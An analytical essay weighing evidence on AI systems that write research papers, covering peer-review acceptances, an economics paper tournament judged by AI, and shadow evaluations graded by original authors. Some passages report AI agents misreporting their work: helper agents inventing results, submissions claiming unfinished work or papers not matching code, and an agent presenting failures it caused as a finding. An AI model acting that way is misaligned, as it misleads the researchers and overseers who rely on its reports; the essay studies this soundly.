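
The team had promised to withdraw any paper that passed, so the organisers never made a formal decision on this one. Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) acknowledges that the organisers could still have rejected it. But *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the team's account in *Nature*, reports that the organisers later said they would very probably have accepted it.

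The successful paper described an attempt to help a neural network handle new combinations of familiar parts. During training, the method penalized abrupt changes in how the network represented successive inputs. The paper reported that the penalty didn't help.

The team examined the code and found that about 57% of the test data also appeared in the training data, an overlap that a reviewer could not have seen from the paper. The paper also credited a well-known type of network to a 2016 textbook instead of its inventors, and described one of its own figures incorrectly. The team rated the paper a borderline acceptance for the workshop and thought none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference.

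The team also worried that readers would think the penalty applied to the network's hidden states, its internal memory, when it applied to the input. One reviewer, who gave the paper a 7, seems to have made this mistake, because their summary describes a penalty on the hidden state. Another, who gave it a 6, chose a confidence level that means they quite likely misunderstood central parts of the paper. So two of the three favourable scores are weaker evidence than they look.

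Jeff Clune, one of the researchers, estimated that the system produced a passable paper within 15 hours for about $140, according to Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready*. A graduate student might need a whole semester for a first workshop paper. The $140 seems to cover a single run, though, so the manuscripts the team discarded would add to the cost.

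### Zochi, Carl and a conference talk in 2026

Zochi, a system by the company Intology, passed a harder test in 2025, when the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) accepted one of Zochi's papers for the main part of its annual conference. ACL (2025) accepted 1,700 of more than 8,300 submissions for the main conference, about a fifth. According to Intology's announcement, reposted as *zochi publishes a paper*, the paper's final review score was in the top 8.2%.

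People helped Zochi quite a lot, although Intology says it passed peer review "independently". They chose the general subject, how users get AI models to ignore their safety rules. They also made the figures, fixed small errors, checked the results and code, and wrote the reply to the reviewers, which gives authors a chance to answer objections before the final decision. An earlier version had also been through review at an ICLR workshop. Still, if Intology's account is right, Zochi devised the method and ran all the experiments, which probably makes this the most impressive of the 2025 acceptances.

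Autoscience's AI system, Carl, had three of four papers accepted at ICLR workshops in 2025. Undark (2026) notes that the papers had "varying levels of human input". Sakana AI says a rival's papers, apparently these, were only partly AI-written, because people had written the section on earlier research, polished the language and corrected the citations. It also says the papers went to a track with lower requirements, which accepted them even though reviewers on average recommended rejection.

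Autoscience sees the comparison differently, pointing out that Carl's papers passed the final stage of review and had a higher acceptance rate, with three of four accepted against Sakana's one of three (Buntz, 2025, *Startup Autoscience says its AI agent Carl just wrote the first academically...*). These rates are very weak evidence that Carl is better. If both systems had the same chance with every paper and four of the seven papers passed, Carl would still have had at least three of the four acceptances 37% of the time. Carl later had a full-length workshop paper accepted, and Autoscience says that people edited only its citations and formatting.

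In 2026 a newer Sakana system helped to write a paper that the artificial-life conference ALIFE accepted as a talk at its main meeting. One reviewer recommended a strong accept, one a weak accept and one a weak reject. The paper describes a way to train neural networks without backpropagation, the standard method. Lange, Grillotti and colleagues (2026) state in *The Agentic Scientist* that human researchers produced it with the system as a tool. People chose the direction, the benchmarks and the rules for a valid result, and they moved the method to a new kind of task halfway through.

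They also counted their edits, which few teams do. Before submission, they added words equal to 17.5% of the AI's draft and deleted 10.7%. After the reviews, they added another 32.8% and deleted 15.6%. But the most important changes can be only a few words long. The draft claimed that the new method "significantly exceeds" the standard one on certain tasks, and the researchers changed this to "performs on par", which removed the claim that the new method was better on those tasks.

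### What an acceptance is worth

The ICLR workshop accepted 70% of its submissions, while the main conference accepted 32%. Jodi Schneider, an information scientist, told Scientific American that a mediocre graduate student could also get one paper in three into such a workshop.

Reviewers also disagree a great deal. NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning conference, measured this in 2014 and 2021 by having two committees independently judge some of the same papers. Lu and colleagues calculate from the 2021 results that the committees agreed on about 73% of papers, but many of these were rejections. One committee rejected 52% of the papers the other accepted, and accepted 17% of the papers the other rejected.

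An accepted paper was therefore almost three times as likely as a rejected one to pass a second committee (48% against 17%), so acceptance is some evidence of quality. But the second committee would have rejected slightly more than half of the accepted papers. Workshop reviews may be noisier still, since junior researchers often review for new workshops, as Mike Cook, an AI researcher, pointed out in TechCrunch's *Sakana claims its AI-generated paper passed peer review*. The three reviewers of the AI Scientist's second paper disagreed widely, giving it scores of 3, 7 and 4.

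This noise helps anyone who submits several papers. Suppose that a weak paper has a 20% chance of passing, and a team submits three, each with an independent chance. All three fail with probability 0.8^3, so the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.8^3 = 1 − 0.512 ≈ 0.49,

or about 49%. With ten such papers it is 89%, and at $140 each the ten would cost $1,400.

One of the AI Scientist's three submissions passed, but three are too few to tell whether its papers were weak or average. If each paper were weak and had a 20% chance of passing, exactly one of three would pass 38% of the time (3 × 0.2 × 0.8^2). If each had a 70% chance, like an average submission to the workshop, exactly one would pass 19% of the time (3 × 0.7 × 0.3^2). The result is therefore only about twice as likely if the papers were weak.

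The papers' chances of acceptance are also not really independent. If one system writes all the papers, they may share a fault that every reviewer dislikes, which makes it less likely that at least one passes. But the team probably raised each paper's chance by choosing the best manuscripts. Autoscience's founder, Eliot Cowan, describes selection on a larger scale in *Autoscience raises $14M seed round to scale its autonomous AI research lab* (Buntz, 2026), where he says his company finds it useful to set 100 systems to work on the same goal and keep the best result. An acceptance rate means little unless the developer also reports how many papers the system wrote and how people chose among them.

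Even at a selective conference, reviewers can miss obvious faults. When ACL checked the final versions of papers it had accepted for 2026, it found more than 100 that cited works that don't exist, and it rejected them. Humans may have written some of these papers.

### A blind comparison instead of a submission

A team can avoid some of these problems by recruiting its own judges. Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Medical AI Scientist*, built a system that does research on AI for medicine. Ten experts scored 20 papers, five by the system and 15 by humans, without knowing which were which. The human papers came from three established conferences, and all 20 papers were about detecting diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. Each expert had at least five years' experience as a lead author in the field.

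The experts scored the AI papers about the same as the human ones for novelty, reproducibility, coherence and clarity. The AI papers scored slightly lower on coverage, which includes the range of datasets and rival methods tested (3.44 out of 5, against 3.68 for the human papers).

This design has advantages over a conference submission. It includes a comparison group, the same people judge both kinds of paper, and the scores show how far apart the papers are, whereas a conference only accepts or rejects. Because the papers share a topic, neither kind benefits from an easier subject.

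The study's main limitation is that it included only five AI papers. If the quality of each kind of paper varies with a standard deviation of half a point, the difference in average quality between five AI papers and 15 human ones would be uncertain by about half a point either way, even if the experts judged every paper perfectly. Adding experts wouldn't reduce this uncertainty, because it comes from the choice of papers. The results suggest a very large gap is unlikely, at least on this topic, but the study could easily have missed a moderate one. It also can't show how the system would do on another disease. Specialists may have recognised some of the published papers, which would have undone the blinding.

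Wu and colleagues also say that their AI-written papers beat those from two of the three conferences. The clearest support comes from an AI judge, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which gave the AI papers an average of 4.60, compared with 4.06 and 3.74 for papers from those two conferences and 4.86 for papers from the third, MICCAI. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) warns against trusting this judge on its own.

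The system also had a paper accepted at the 2025 International Conference on AI Scientists, which accepted 36.8% of submissions. That acceptance may not reflect human judgment either, because the conference used an automated review process with three AI reviewers, according to *MLReplicate* (2026), though people may have made the decision on this paper.

Other AI judges have rated such papers very differently. The one in *ScientistOne* (2026) accepted none of 15 papers by the second AI Scientist. In *ScientistTwo*, Pfister (2026) reports that AI reviewers rated a newer system's papers higher on average than human papers that leading conferences had accepted. The newer system may well be much better, but an AI judge can also be too generous. When Lu and colleagues gave equal weight to accepted and rejected papers, the AI Scientist's own automated reviewer matched conference decisions about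 as well as a second human committee at NeurIPS did. But the automated reviewer would have accepted 52% of the 2025 papers that the conference rejected, while the human committee accepted only 17% of the rejected papers it reviewed.

### Whether the papers add anything new

Many critics doubt that these papers contribute much. Lu and colleagues themselves list "naive or underdeveloped ideas" among the AI Scientist's common failures, and say it is unclear whether AI can make great conceptual leaps. Maria Liakata, who studies language processing, told Scientific American that the system lacks any real novelty. Matthew Guzdial, another AI researcher, objected in TechCrunch that people had picked the papers they thought might be accepted. He thought this showed what humans and AI can do together, not that AI alone can advance science.

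The developers reply that without any selection the system would still have written the same papers, but also others, at a higher total cost. That is true, and it rebuts the charge that people secretly improved the text. It doesn't fully rebut Guzdial's objection, because someone still has to recognise the good paper among the others. The developers could have submitted everything, but they didn't want to burden the reviewers.

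They have a better answer to the complaint that the workshop was about negative results. Journals and conferences tend to ignore failed experiments, so other researchers waste time repeating them, and a paper that reports a failure clearly can be useful. But the experiment has to be sound, and the overlap between training and test data leaves that in doubt.

Clune concedes that the papers are "okay but not great". He thinks that some of the ideas were truly creative, that the system mostly struggled to carry them out, and that better models should fix this. Si and colleagues' experiment gives some reason for caution, because its AI ideas lost their lead even when human researchers carried them out. But those ideas came from a 2024 model, and Clune is right that the models have improved quickly since.

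Sakana's later work offers some support for both sides. Lange and colleagues say that fully autonomous research agents still have a limited "ideation radius" and tend to make small improvements to what they already have. This is close to the critics' view, and it is one reason the new system lets people steer. Yet when the researchers ran the system without human steering, it designed an optimisation method that matched or beat a standard one on five of seven new control tasks. The method is now part of evosax, an open-source library. Lange wrote evosax, so the method's inclusion doesn't yet show that anyone outside the team finds it valuable.

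## Economics papers in a tournament against published work

One accepted paper is weak evidence of how good a system's papers usually are. Economists at the University of Zurich tested many more in Project APE (Autonomous Policy Evaluation), which Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) describe in *Verifying the Verifiers*. Between January and April 2026, the project had AI write 1,000 papers, each estimating the effect of a policy such as a tax, a subsidy or a law. The economists automated this work because nobody rigorously evaluates most of the world's policies. An AI judge compared the papers with articles from leading journals.

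### How Project APE writes and judges papers

*Project APE*, an online summary of the lab's methods, describes how the system works. Claude Code, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, does most of the work, with help from 11 models from seven providers:

1. Claude proposes research questions, and other models rank them.
2. It downloads data from public sources. If it can't get the data, it is supposed to switch to another question instead of inventing any.
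3. It writes and runs the statistical code, then drafts the paper.
4. Other models review the theory, the tables and figures, the prose, and finally the whole paper, as a journal referee would. Claude then revises it.
5. Automated checks look for fabricated data and rerun the code. A paper that fails them gets "virtual losses", which count as defeats in the tournament.

People had a small part in this. In early 2026 someone started each paper by filling in a short form with the policy area, the statistical method and whether to use modern or historical data.

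In the tournament, Google's Gemini compares papers blind, two at a time. The lab chose a judge from a different company than the model that writes the AI papers, so that the judge wouldn't favour its own writing. Gemini judges each pair twice, with the order swapped, because AI judges can favour whichever paper comes first. According to *Following the Crowd* (Zampa, 2026), the judge's instructions reward novel questions, credible methods and openness about limitations, even when a paper finds no effect. The human-written papers are 43 recent articles, nine from the *American Economic Review* and the rest from the *American Economic Journal: Economic Policy*.

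### From wins to ratings

The project turns the results into ratings with TrueSkill, a system from Microsoft. TrueSkill keeps two numbers for each paper: an estimate of its quality, μ, and an uncertainty, σ, which describes how far off the estimate might be. After a match, the winner's estimate goes up and the loser's goes down. The changes are larger when the result is a surprise, and when the system is still unsure about the paper. The predicted chance that paper A beats paper B is

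Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / c),

where *c* is the total noise and Φ is the normal distribution function, which gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point. The noise combines the uncertainty about both papers with β, the random variation in how a paper does from match to match:

c² = σ_A² + σ_B² + 2β².

If the two papers are equally good, A's chance of winning is Φ(0), or 50%. If A is better by one unit of noise, its chance is Φ(1), or about 84%.

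In February 2026 the project's home page reported a 3.5% win rate for AI papers against human ones. Since Φ(−1.81) ≈ 0.035, the formula puts a typical AI paper about 1.8 noise units below a typical published article. *The Ideation Bottleneck* (Li, 2026) reports that by April the human papers were winning 82.9% of matches. If there were no draws, the AI papers won 17.1%, which implies a gap of about 0.95 noise units, roughly half the earlier one.

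The AI papers may not have improved that much. In the meantime, the project seems to have changed its judge from Gemini 3 Flash to the lighter Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. A less reliable judge adds noise, and the formula measures the gap in units of noise, so the measured gap would shrink even if the papers stayed the same.

The leaderboard ranks papers by μ − 3σ, a paper's estimated rating minus three times the uncertainty in that estimate, so a few lucky wins can't put a paper at the top. A paper with an estimate of 30 and an uncertainty of 2 scores 24, and ranks above one with an estimate of 33 and an uncertainty of 4, which scores 21. Zampa found that human papers averaged 27.8 on this measure and AI papers 12.3. That gap probably exaggerates the difference in quality. About 40 human papers had to serve as opponents for nearly a thousand AI papers, so the human papers have probably played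 more matches each and lose fewer points for uncertainty.

### Ideas and execution

To investigate why the AI papers lost, Li scored the ideas and execution of 912 of them and 41 of the human papers. For the ideas, Li had a language model condense each abstract and introduction into one paragraph on the question, the approach and the claimed contribution, leaving out the results. Two models trained on past publication decisions estimated the chance that the idea was "exceptional", meaning good enough for a top general journal. For execution, Gemini marked each full paper out of 5 against a six-part rubric.

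| Measure | Human papers | AI papers | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the idea is exceptional | 47.1% | 16.5% | 2.23 |
| Execution overall | 4.38 | 3.84 | 0.90 |
| Explaining why an effect arises and where else it would hold | 4.20 | 3.32 | 1.43 |
| Data quality | 4.85 | 4.03 | 1.05 |
| Robustness checks | 3.98 | 3.91 | 0.08 |

Li attributes about 71% of the overall gap to ideas and 29% to execution. The 71% is the effect size for ideas divided by the sum of the effect sizes for ideas and execution (2.23 / (2.23 + 0.90)). Squaring the effect sizes first, as is usual when dividing up variance, would have given ideas 86%. Neither percentage measures how many more matches the AI would win with better ideas. A paper's execution score predicts its tournament rank better than its idea score does (the correlations are 0.40 and 0.22).

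The idea scores also look unreliable in absolute terms. Li's instructions define an exceptional idea as one suited to journals like the *American Economic Review*, and place the *American Economic Journal* series one tier lower, under "strong". Only nine of the 41 human papers came from the *Review*, but one of the two models rated 30 of the 41 exceptional, so it put at least 21 above the tier of the journal that had published them. The same model rated 88% of the AI ideas strong or better, which seems just as generous. Both models had learned mostly from decisions about management research. They may still have ranked the ideas in roughly the right order, but scores like these can't show how close AI is to a top journal's standard.

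Part of the execution gap comes from the project's rules, which limit its agent to public data. An economist can spend years getting access to confidential tax records, or run an experiment. Randomized trials made up 10% of the human papers and 0.2% of the AI ones. Difference-in-differences appeared in 74% of the AI papers and 24% of the human ones. This method compares how an outcome changed in places that adopted a policy with how it changed in places that didn't. Li suggests that models have learned to treat it as the default, and that this limits the questions they can come up with. But the system was built to look for policy changes, which suit the method, and the people who filled in the form may also have asked for it.

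Seven of the 912 AI papers (0.8%) beat the median human paper on both ideas and execution. Only about a quarter of the human papers should pass the same test, because the two scores are almost unrelated.

### Crowded subjects

Zampa asked whether AI writes better papers on subjects that economists have already studied heavily. The study mapped the abstracts of 981 AI papers and 41 human ones alongside 1.67 million other economics abstracts, placing texts with similar meanings close together. A paper counts as being in a crowded area if its 100 nearest neighbours are very close.

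AI papers in more crowded areas did somewhat better. An increase of one standard deviation in crowding was associated with 45 more points (95% confidence interval 7 to 83) on the Elo scale, another rating system the project reports. On the usual version of that scale, gaining 45 points raises a paper's chance of beating a previously equal opponent from 50% to about 56%. The effect is small compared with the 480-point gap between the average human paper and the average AI paper.

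For human papers the increase was 11 points, with an interval from −34 to 56. *The Economist*, which Cowen (2026) quotes in *AIs vs. humans in economics papers*, reported that humans did equally well however large the existing literature was. That claim is too strong. There were only 41 human papers, and their interval includes the AI's 45-point increase, so a larger literature might help humans just as much. The difference between the two groups is statistically significant on the TrueSkill measure but not on Elo.

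The AI result could plausibly arise because models write better papers on subjects well covered in their training data, or because the judge gives higher marks to familiar subjects. Zampa leans towards the first explanation, since a judge that favours familiar subjects should also favour human papers on crowded subjects. But that argument depends on the human papers showing no such pattern, and this is the weakest part of the evidence. Having economists judge a sample of the matches would be a better test.

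### The same question for everyone

Serafin Grundl of the US Federal Reserve also used AI judges in 2026, and they ranked the human work last. That work came from an earlier experiment on how much researchers' answers differ, in which 146 research teams did the same task three times (Huntington-Klein, Portner and many co-authors, 2025, *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics*).

RM Compare's *When AI Beats Economists* (2026) describes the task. The teams used the same data to estimate whether eligibility for DACA, a programme that lets some immigrants who came to the US as children work legally, made people more likely to work full time. In the first round each team designed its own study, in the second it followed a set design, and in the third it also received a cleaned dataset.

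Grundl gave the same tasks to three AI agents, running each many times. AI reviewers then read the code and reports and ranked them in groups of four, each with one human submission and three AI submissions. Marginal Revolution's *A Comparison of Agentic AI Systems and Human Economists* quotes the result. Three reviewer models ranked the same 300 groups, and their average rankings all gave the same order. OpenAI's Codex came first with GPT-5.4 and second with GPT-5.3-Codex, Claude Code with Opus 4.6 came third, and the human teams came last.

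Two of the reviewers, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, were also contestants. Opus 4.6 ranked Claude Code below both versions of Codex, so it doesn't seem to have favoured its own work. All three reviewers could still prefer AI work, as AI judges did with research proposals.

The estimates provide some evidence that doesn't depend on the reviewers. The median AI and human answers were similar, but more of the human answers were extreme. This suggests that the agents made fewer large mistakes. However, nobody knows the true effect, and an extreme answer could come from the one team that spotted a problem. Repeated runs of one model are also less independent than 146 teams. If a model misunderstands a variable the same way every time, its answers will agree closely and all be wrong.

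The human reports may not have been the teams' best work either. The teams wrote them for a study of how analysts differ, so they had little reason to polish them as they would a journal article.

### Why the two rankings differ

Claude Opus 4.6 took part in both comparisons, so a difference between AI models can't be the main explanation. Almost everything else was different.

| | Project APE | Grundl |
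|---|---|---|
| Question | Chosen by each author or agent | The same for everyone |
| Data | Public data for AI, no such limit for humans | The same for everyone |
| Human side | Recent articles from two leading journals | Work by 146 research teams |
| What the judge read | The paper | The code and the report |
| Result | Humans won 83% of matches | Humans ranked last of four |

Published articles are a small, selected part of what economists write, and this alone can produce a very low win rate for AI. Suppose a journal accepts exactly the best 5% of submissions, and AI papers are, on the whole, as good as those submissions. The average accepted article is then better than 97.5% of submissions, so with a flawless judge, AI would win only 2.5% of its matches. Real editors and judges make mistakes, which would bring the rate closer to 50%. So a win rate of 3.5% or 17% doesn't show that AI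 papers are worse than the typical economist's submission.

Zampa suggests including unpublished and rejected papers in the comparison. The economist Scott Cunningham had AI write a paper on marijuana legalization in about three and a half hours while he watched Netflix. In *Claude Code 29*, he proposes testing whether AI papers can get past the first editorial screening at good specialist journals, because most economists publish there.

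Grundl's comparison avoids this selection, but it also leaves out the choice of question, which may be what people who write top articles do best. If Li is right that ideas are the AI's main weakness, setting the question in advance would remove much of the humans' advantage. The 146 teams may also have been less skilled or less motivated than people who publish in the *American Economic Review*. Giving Grundl's task to some of those people would help separate the two explanations.

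### What an AI judge can certify

If AI judges tend to favour AI work, Project APE's result is more convincing than Grundl's, because its judge, Gemini, preferred the human papers anyway. But Gemini may have preferred them for another reason. Zampa points out that it could have seen the published articles or earlier drafts during training, in which case the comparison wasn't properly blind. IZA, a labour economics institute, reports a study in which AI judges favoured well-known economists and prestigious institutions even when the research was identical.

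More matches would not correct such a bias. They reduce σ, but σ only measures the uncertainty in estimating this particular judge's opinion. If the judge consistently overrates long lists of robustness checks, thousands of matches will produce a very precise ranking with the same bias.

A judge that reads only the finished paper also can't confirm that its numbers are right. In *AI Agents and Prompt Engineering in Econometric Coding*, Galiani, López and Sosa (2026) compared agents with ordinary chatbots. Agents eliminated almost all the failures in which a script crashed or left out results, but only about half of those in which the script ran and returned a wrong value. In a paper, that wrong value looks like any other estimate. Grundl's reviewers had a better chance of catching such errors because they read the code.

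The judge also can't tell whether the theory came before the result. According to Penn State, researchers took 95 signals from a search through financial data and had Claude Opus 4.1 write four papers about each one. All four reported the same result but offered different theories to explain it. A judge who saw only one of them might well find its theory convincing. *AI-Generated Economics Papers* (Furman, 2026) describes a system that the economist Jason Furman built in August 2026 to try to prevent this. The system writes and time-stamps its analysis plan before it has any results. A judge could check that record, but only if the tournament supplied it with the paper.

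Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott did not think the tournament settled how good their papers were. They write that the papers' quality was "unknown to us" until they scanned them with AI verifiers, which look for specific kinds of error. They first tested how many known errors the verifiers could find. When a paper had a single error, the best models found it about 30% of the time in early 2025, about 83% by February 2026 and 99% in July. The verifiers missed more when a paper had several errors, and their stated confidence was a poor guide to when a person should check.

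According to *The Economist*, the scans found errors in all 1,000 papers and at least one severe error in 842. Some errors invalidated a paper's main result. The judge must sometimes have preferred a severely flawed paper to a published article, unless the other 158 papers won nearly all of the AI's matches.

Published articles have errors too. For *The Economist*, the research-checking firm Refine used several AI models and a brief human review to check 100 papers recently accepted by the top five economics journals, and found a grave error in one in ten. The check of the AI papers used different methods, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but the gap is so large that AI papers probably do have serious errors more often. *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research* (Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro, 2026) had AI rerun the data and code behind 4,452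 articles. The AI flagged discrepancies in 3,460 of the articles or their appendices, though some of these may be trivial. A fair comparison of error rates would require running the same verifier on AI and published papers and having economists check a sample of what it flagged.

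## Research graded by people who had done the same work

Referees usually haven't considered a paper's question before they receive the paper. Someone who has just spent months on the same question knows which approaches fail and which datasets make the question look easier than it is, so they are less likely to be fooled by a paper that is well written but has little substance.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent the central question of a research paper that was not yet public, then asked the paper's authors to review the agent's work as if for a conference. They call this a shadow evaluation because the agent follows the original study without seeing it.

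Shadow evaluations are a kind of open-world evaluation, Kapoor and colleagues' term for tests in which an agent attempts a long, messy, realistic task only a few times, often with some human help. People judge the attempts in an open-ended way, for instance by reading the agent's logs. The breathing-exercise app was one such task. In another, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic had Claude agents write a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions, and the result could compile the core of the Linux operating system. These evaluations can show why an agent failed, which a benchmark score usually can't. But a few runs can't show how often it would fail, and the people running them make many choices that could affect the result.

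### Two questions without published answers

Both questions came from papers submitted to the 2026 NeurIPS conference. One question, from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, was about personas, a language model's stable patterns of behaviour, such as caution or cheerfulness. Developers can shift these with prompts or by adjusting the model's internal activity as it runs. The researchers asked whether they could instead treat each trait as a direction in the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, and then measure and combine the traits. The agent had to produce a method, evidence on whether the traits were independent, and at least one test on a behaviour it had not trained for.

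The other question, from a group at the University of Toronto, concerned models that make predictions from tables of data. A user supplies some rows with known answers and some without, and the model fills in the missing answers with no further training. Its accuracy can fall without warning if the rows without answers differ from those with them. The agent had to design a detector that raises an alarm when accuracy falls but ignores harmless changes, such as a different scale of measurement. The detector also had to use a feature specific to these models, so that it would work worse, or not at all, on older kinds.

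Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 inside OpenClaw, an open-source program for running agents. Each agent had $3,000 to spend on the model, a separate budget for computing, access to the web and, at first, five days. It could start helper agents and ask for reviews from a helper that saw only the finished PDF and from three outside AI tools. The team intervened three times, to fix a software bug, add a sixth day, and ask for a more readable version of each paper.

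### Why the authors rejected both papers

David Africa, one of the personas researchers, gave the agent's paper 2 out of 6 (reject). Viet Nguyen, from the Toronto group, gave the detector paper 1 (strong reject) and said he was absolutely certain.

Africa couldn't see why the agent had picked its five main traits (formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical), and its results did not extend to a set of ten. He also distrusted how the agent measured the traits. It trained the model on text typical of a trait, then mostly counted how many of the model's words came from a list associated with that trait. A high score might only mean that the model had picked up the vocabulary. The agent also reported in its main result that changing the weights worked no better than adjusting internal activity when both methods had the same capacity, so the benefit of the new method was unclear.

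The detector agent tried several signals inside the model, found none that helped, and concluded that no internal signal could. Nguyen called this "proof by example". He knew from his own work that those signals fail, but he objected to the general conclusion. The agent then proposed a detector that used only the model's predictions. Nguyen thought this detector was close to a copy of published methods. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the detector scored 0.76 on artificial changes to the data and 0.60 on real ones.

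Despite their criticisms, both authors were impressed by the agents' literature search and found that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. Africa thought one finding might be significant: a model could learn the style of harmful answers without giving very harmful answers or taking harmful actions. The agents also ran hundreds of experiments and repaired four rented machines that kept crashing. This surprised the team's collaborators. Nine of the 11 had predicted that an agent would get stuck on errors it couldn't resolve.

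### What went wrong in the logs

Kirgis and colleagues sort the failures into five kinds. The first is poor judgment about what a publishable paper needs. The personas agent had budgeted 42 hours for exploration and planned to evaluate three methods. After five hours it had some basic positive results from one and dropped the other two.

The agents also responded to criticism without much creativity. The detector agent went through ten rounds of AI review and got a weak reject in each. It mostly added caveats or narrowed its claims instead of running the better experiments the reviews called for. The AI reviewers had spotted many of the faults that Nguyen later found, but they listed them among many minor ones, and the agent gave every fault about the same weight.

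The same agent also failed to backtrack. It considered six approaches and ruled them all out within 14 hours. It had more than 100 hours left and could have started again, but it set out to show that no such detector could exist. The design of the test may have encouraged this, since the agent had to hand in a paper and couldn't just report that it had failed.

Neither agent managed its resources well. Both finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent, although they could check the balance at any time. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again.

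Lastly, the agents stopped following some of their instructions. Both papers ran past the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review. Each agent also had one paid credit for the strongest review tool, but only one agent used it. Kirgis and colleagues think the instructions got lost when the software condensed each agent's long history to fit what the model can hold at once.

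These five kinds overlap considerably. The detector agent's decision to write a negative paper could count as poor judgment, a lack of creativity or a failure to backtrack. Team members disagree about which it was. Some think the agents lacked creativity, while others think they committed to a belief too early.

### How much two rejections can show

The design avoids several problems with sending AI papers to a conference. The agents couldn't look up the answer because nobody had published it. The graders knew the subject far better than most referees do, which matters because a second committee would reject about half of the papers a conference accepts. The team also reported its pilot runs, whereas a developer can submit many papers to a conference and mention only the one that was accepted.

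Two papers are a very small sample, though. Before the experiment, 12 collaborators gave a median estimate of 30% for the chance that an agent's paper would earn at least a weak accept. If that was right, both papers would still have failed 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7), so the two rejections alone are hardly any evidence against the forecast. The low scores and the reasons for them are stronger evidence, because a paper with a circular measure was not close to being accepted.

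The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way, which could have affected their reviews. In an aside that he said he wouldn't put in a real review, Africa complained that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper". An outside referee wouldn't have expected it to make the same point. But most of the complaints don't depend on which approach the grader prefers. An unsupported generalisation is a fault in any paper, and the AI reviewer that saw only the PDF also objected to it.

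That agreement is limited evidence that the AI reviewer judges papers well. It rejected every draft, and since both papers were bad, a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well. One of the outside tools, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, was much more lenient. This AI judge, which had rated a medical system's papers above those from two conferences, recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its recommendations too much weight.

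Another reason for caution is that Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, whose co-authors did the grading, are well known for doubting that AI will soon automate its own improvement. They acknowledge their position in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay on the project. They recruited collaborators with other views and would like people who disagree with them to help run future tests.

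The study also lacks a human comparison group with the same limits. The original authors worked for months and used far more computing, and a capable researcher new to the topic might also have written a poor paper in six days. The test therefore shows that the agents couldn't substitute for the original authors, but not whether they do worse than a person would in the same time. Still, the agents left so much of their budget unspent that a shortage of resources probably wasn't the main problem.

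### The model or the software around it

A reader of the essay also objected that the experiment tests OpenClaw as much as Claude. OpenClaw is what researchers call a scaffold, software that gives the model its instructions, stores its notes and starts its helpers. An agent that forgets a page limit or stops too early may have a weak model, a poor scaffold or both. When asked whether a stronger scaffold could prevent a failure, three of the 12 collaborators said yes, eight said maybe and one said no.

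A bug in OpenClaw forced the team's software to restart the session 14 times in the detector run and five times in the personas run, and the agent lost some of its context each time. Kirgis and colleagues think this made little difference, because the run with more restarts failed in the same ways as the other. This is weak evidence, since there was only one main run per question.

Their better answer was to repeat the detector project with a different model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in the company's own Codex software. Like the first agent, the new one ran experiments that were too small and contributed nothing new. It did find a real dataset, whereas the first agent had relied almost entirely on artificial changes. It also made the opposite mistake with money, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days and leaving nearly 100 hours unused.

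The repeat makes it unlikely that OpenClaw alone caused the failures. But it can't separate the effect of the model from that of the scaffold, because the team changed both at once and spent less effort tuning the Codex version. The distinction matters little to someone who wants to hand over a project today, since they have to use some combination of the two, but it matters more for forecasts, because a better scaffold could improve the results without any advance in the models.

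### More papers, and a score without graders

*Into the Unknown*, a study from October 2026, has a much larger sample of 135 submissions, from nine agents that each worked on 15 papers. Under its strict scoring of whole papers, almost every submission got zero. In 120 of them the agent hadn't met the requirements for the method, and 83 missed scientific targets that a scientist had specified. Scores on individual requirements were higher and showed differences between the agents. The three agents with freely downloadable models did worst, passing between 44% and 53% of the requirements specific to each research project.

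The two studies differ in how honestly the agents reported their work. Kirgis and colleagues found no misrepresented results in either final paper. Helper agents had invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent had been told to check their work and caught every case. In *Into the Unknown*, 90 of the 135 submissions had a paper that didn't match its code, and 68 claimed work that the agent had not completed. Both studies used Claude Opus 4.8, so the choice of model can't fully explain the difference. The instruction to check may have helped, or two papers may be too few to reveal a common problem.

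Owen and Bye measured performance instead of using graders, so nobody's attachment to their own approach could have lowered their figure of 15%. The figure is based on only one human technique, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. But such a low figure is a little surprising, because AI has usually done best where it can check its progress, especially in mathematics.

### Everyday research jobs at Epoch AI

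The research group Epoch AI has applied the same principle to shorter jobs, with graders who know what the finished work should look like. In the first of these tests, described in *how close is ai to taking my job*, the researcher Anson Ho gave AI agents tasks that he did regularly, and they failed all of them.

In October 2026, Hong and colleagues expanded this to 11 tasks, which covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, each model got roughly the context that a new employee would, plus its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help. The score was the share of rubric items that the work met, and a score of 100% meant that Epoch would be happy to automate the task.

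The models did better on coding and data analysis than on work that required judgment. For one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their word limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about those models' abilities. A grader who has run such experiments would immediately suspect the settings, but a reader who saw only the write-up might well believe the finding.

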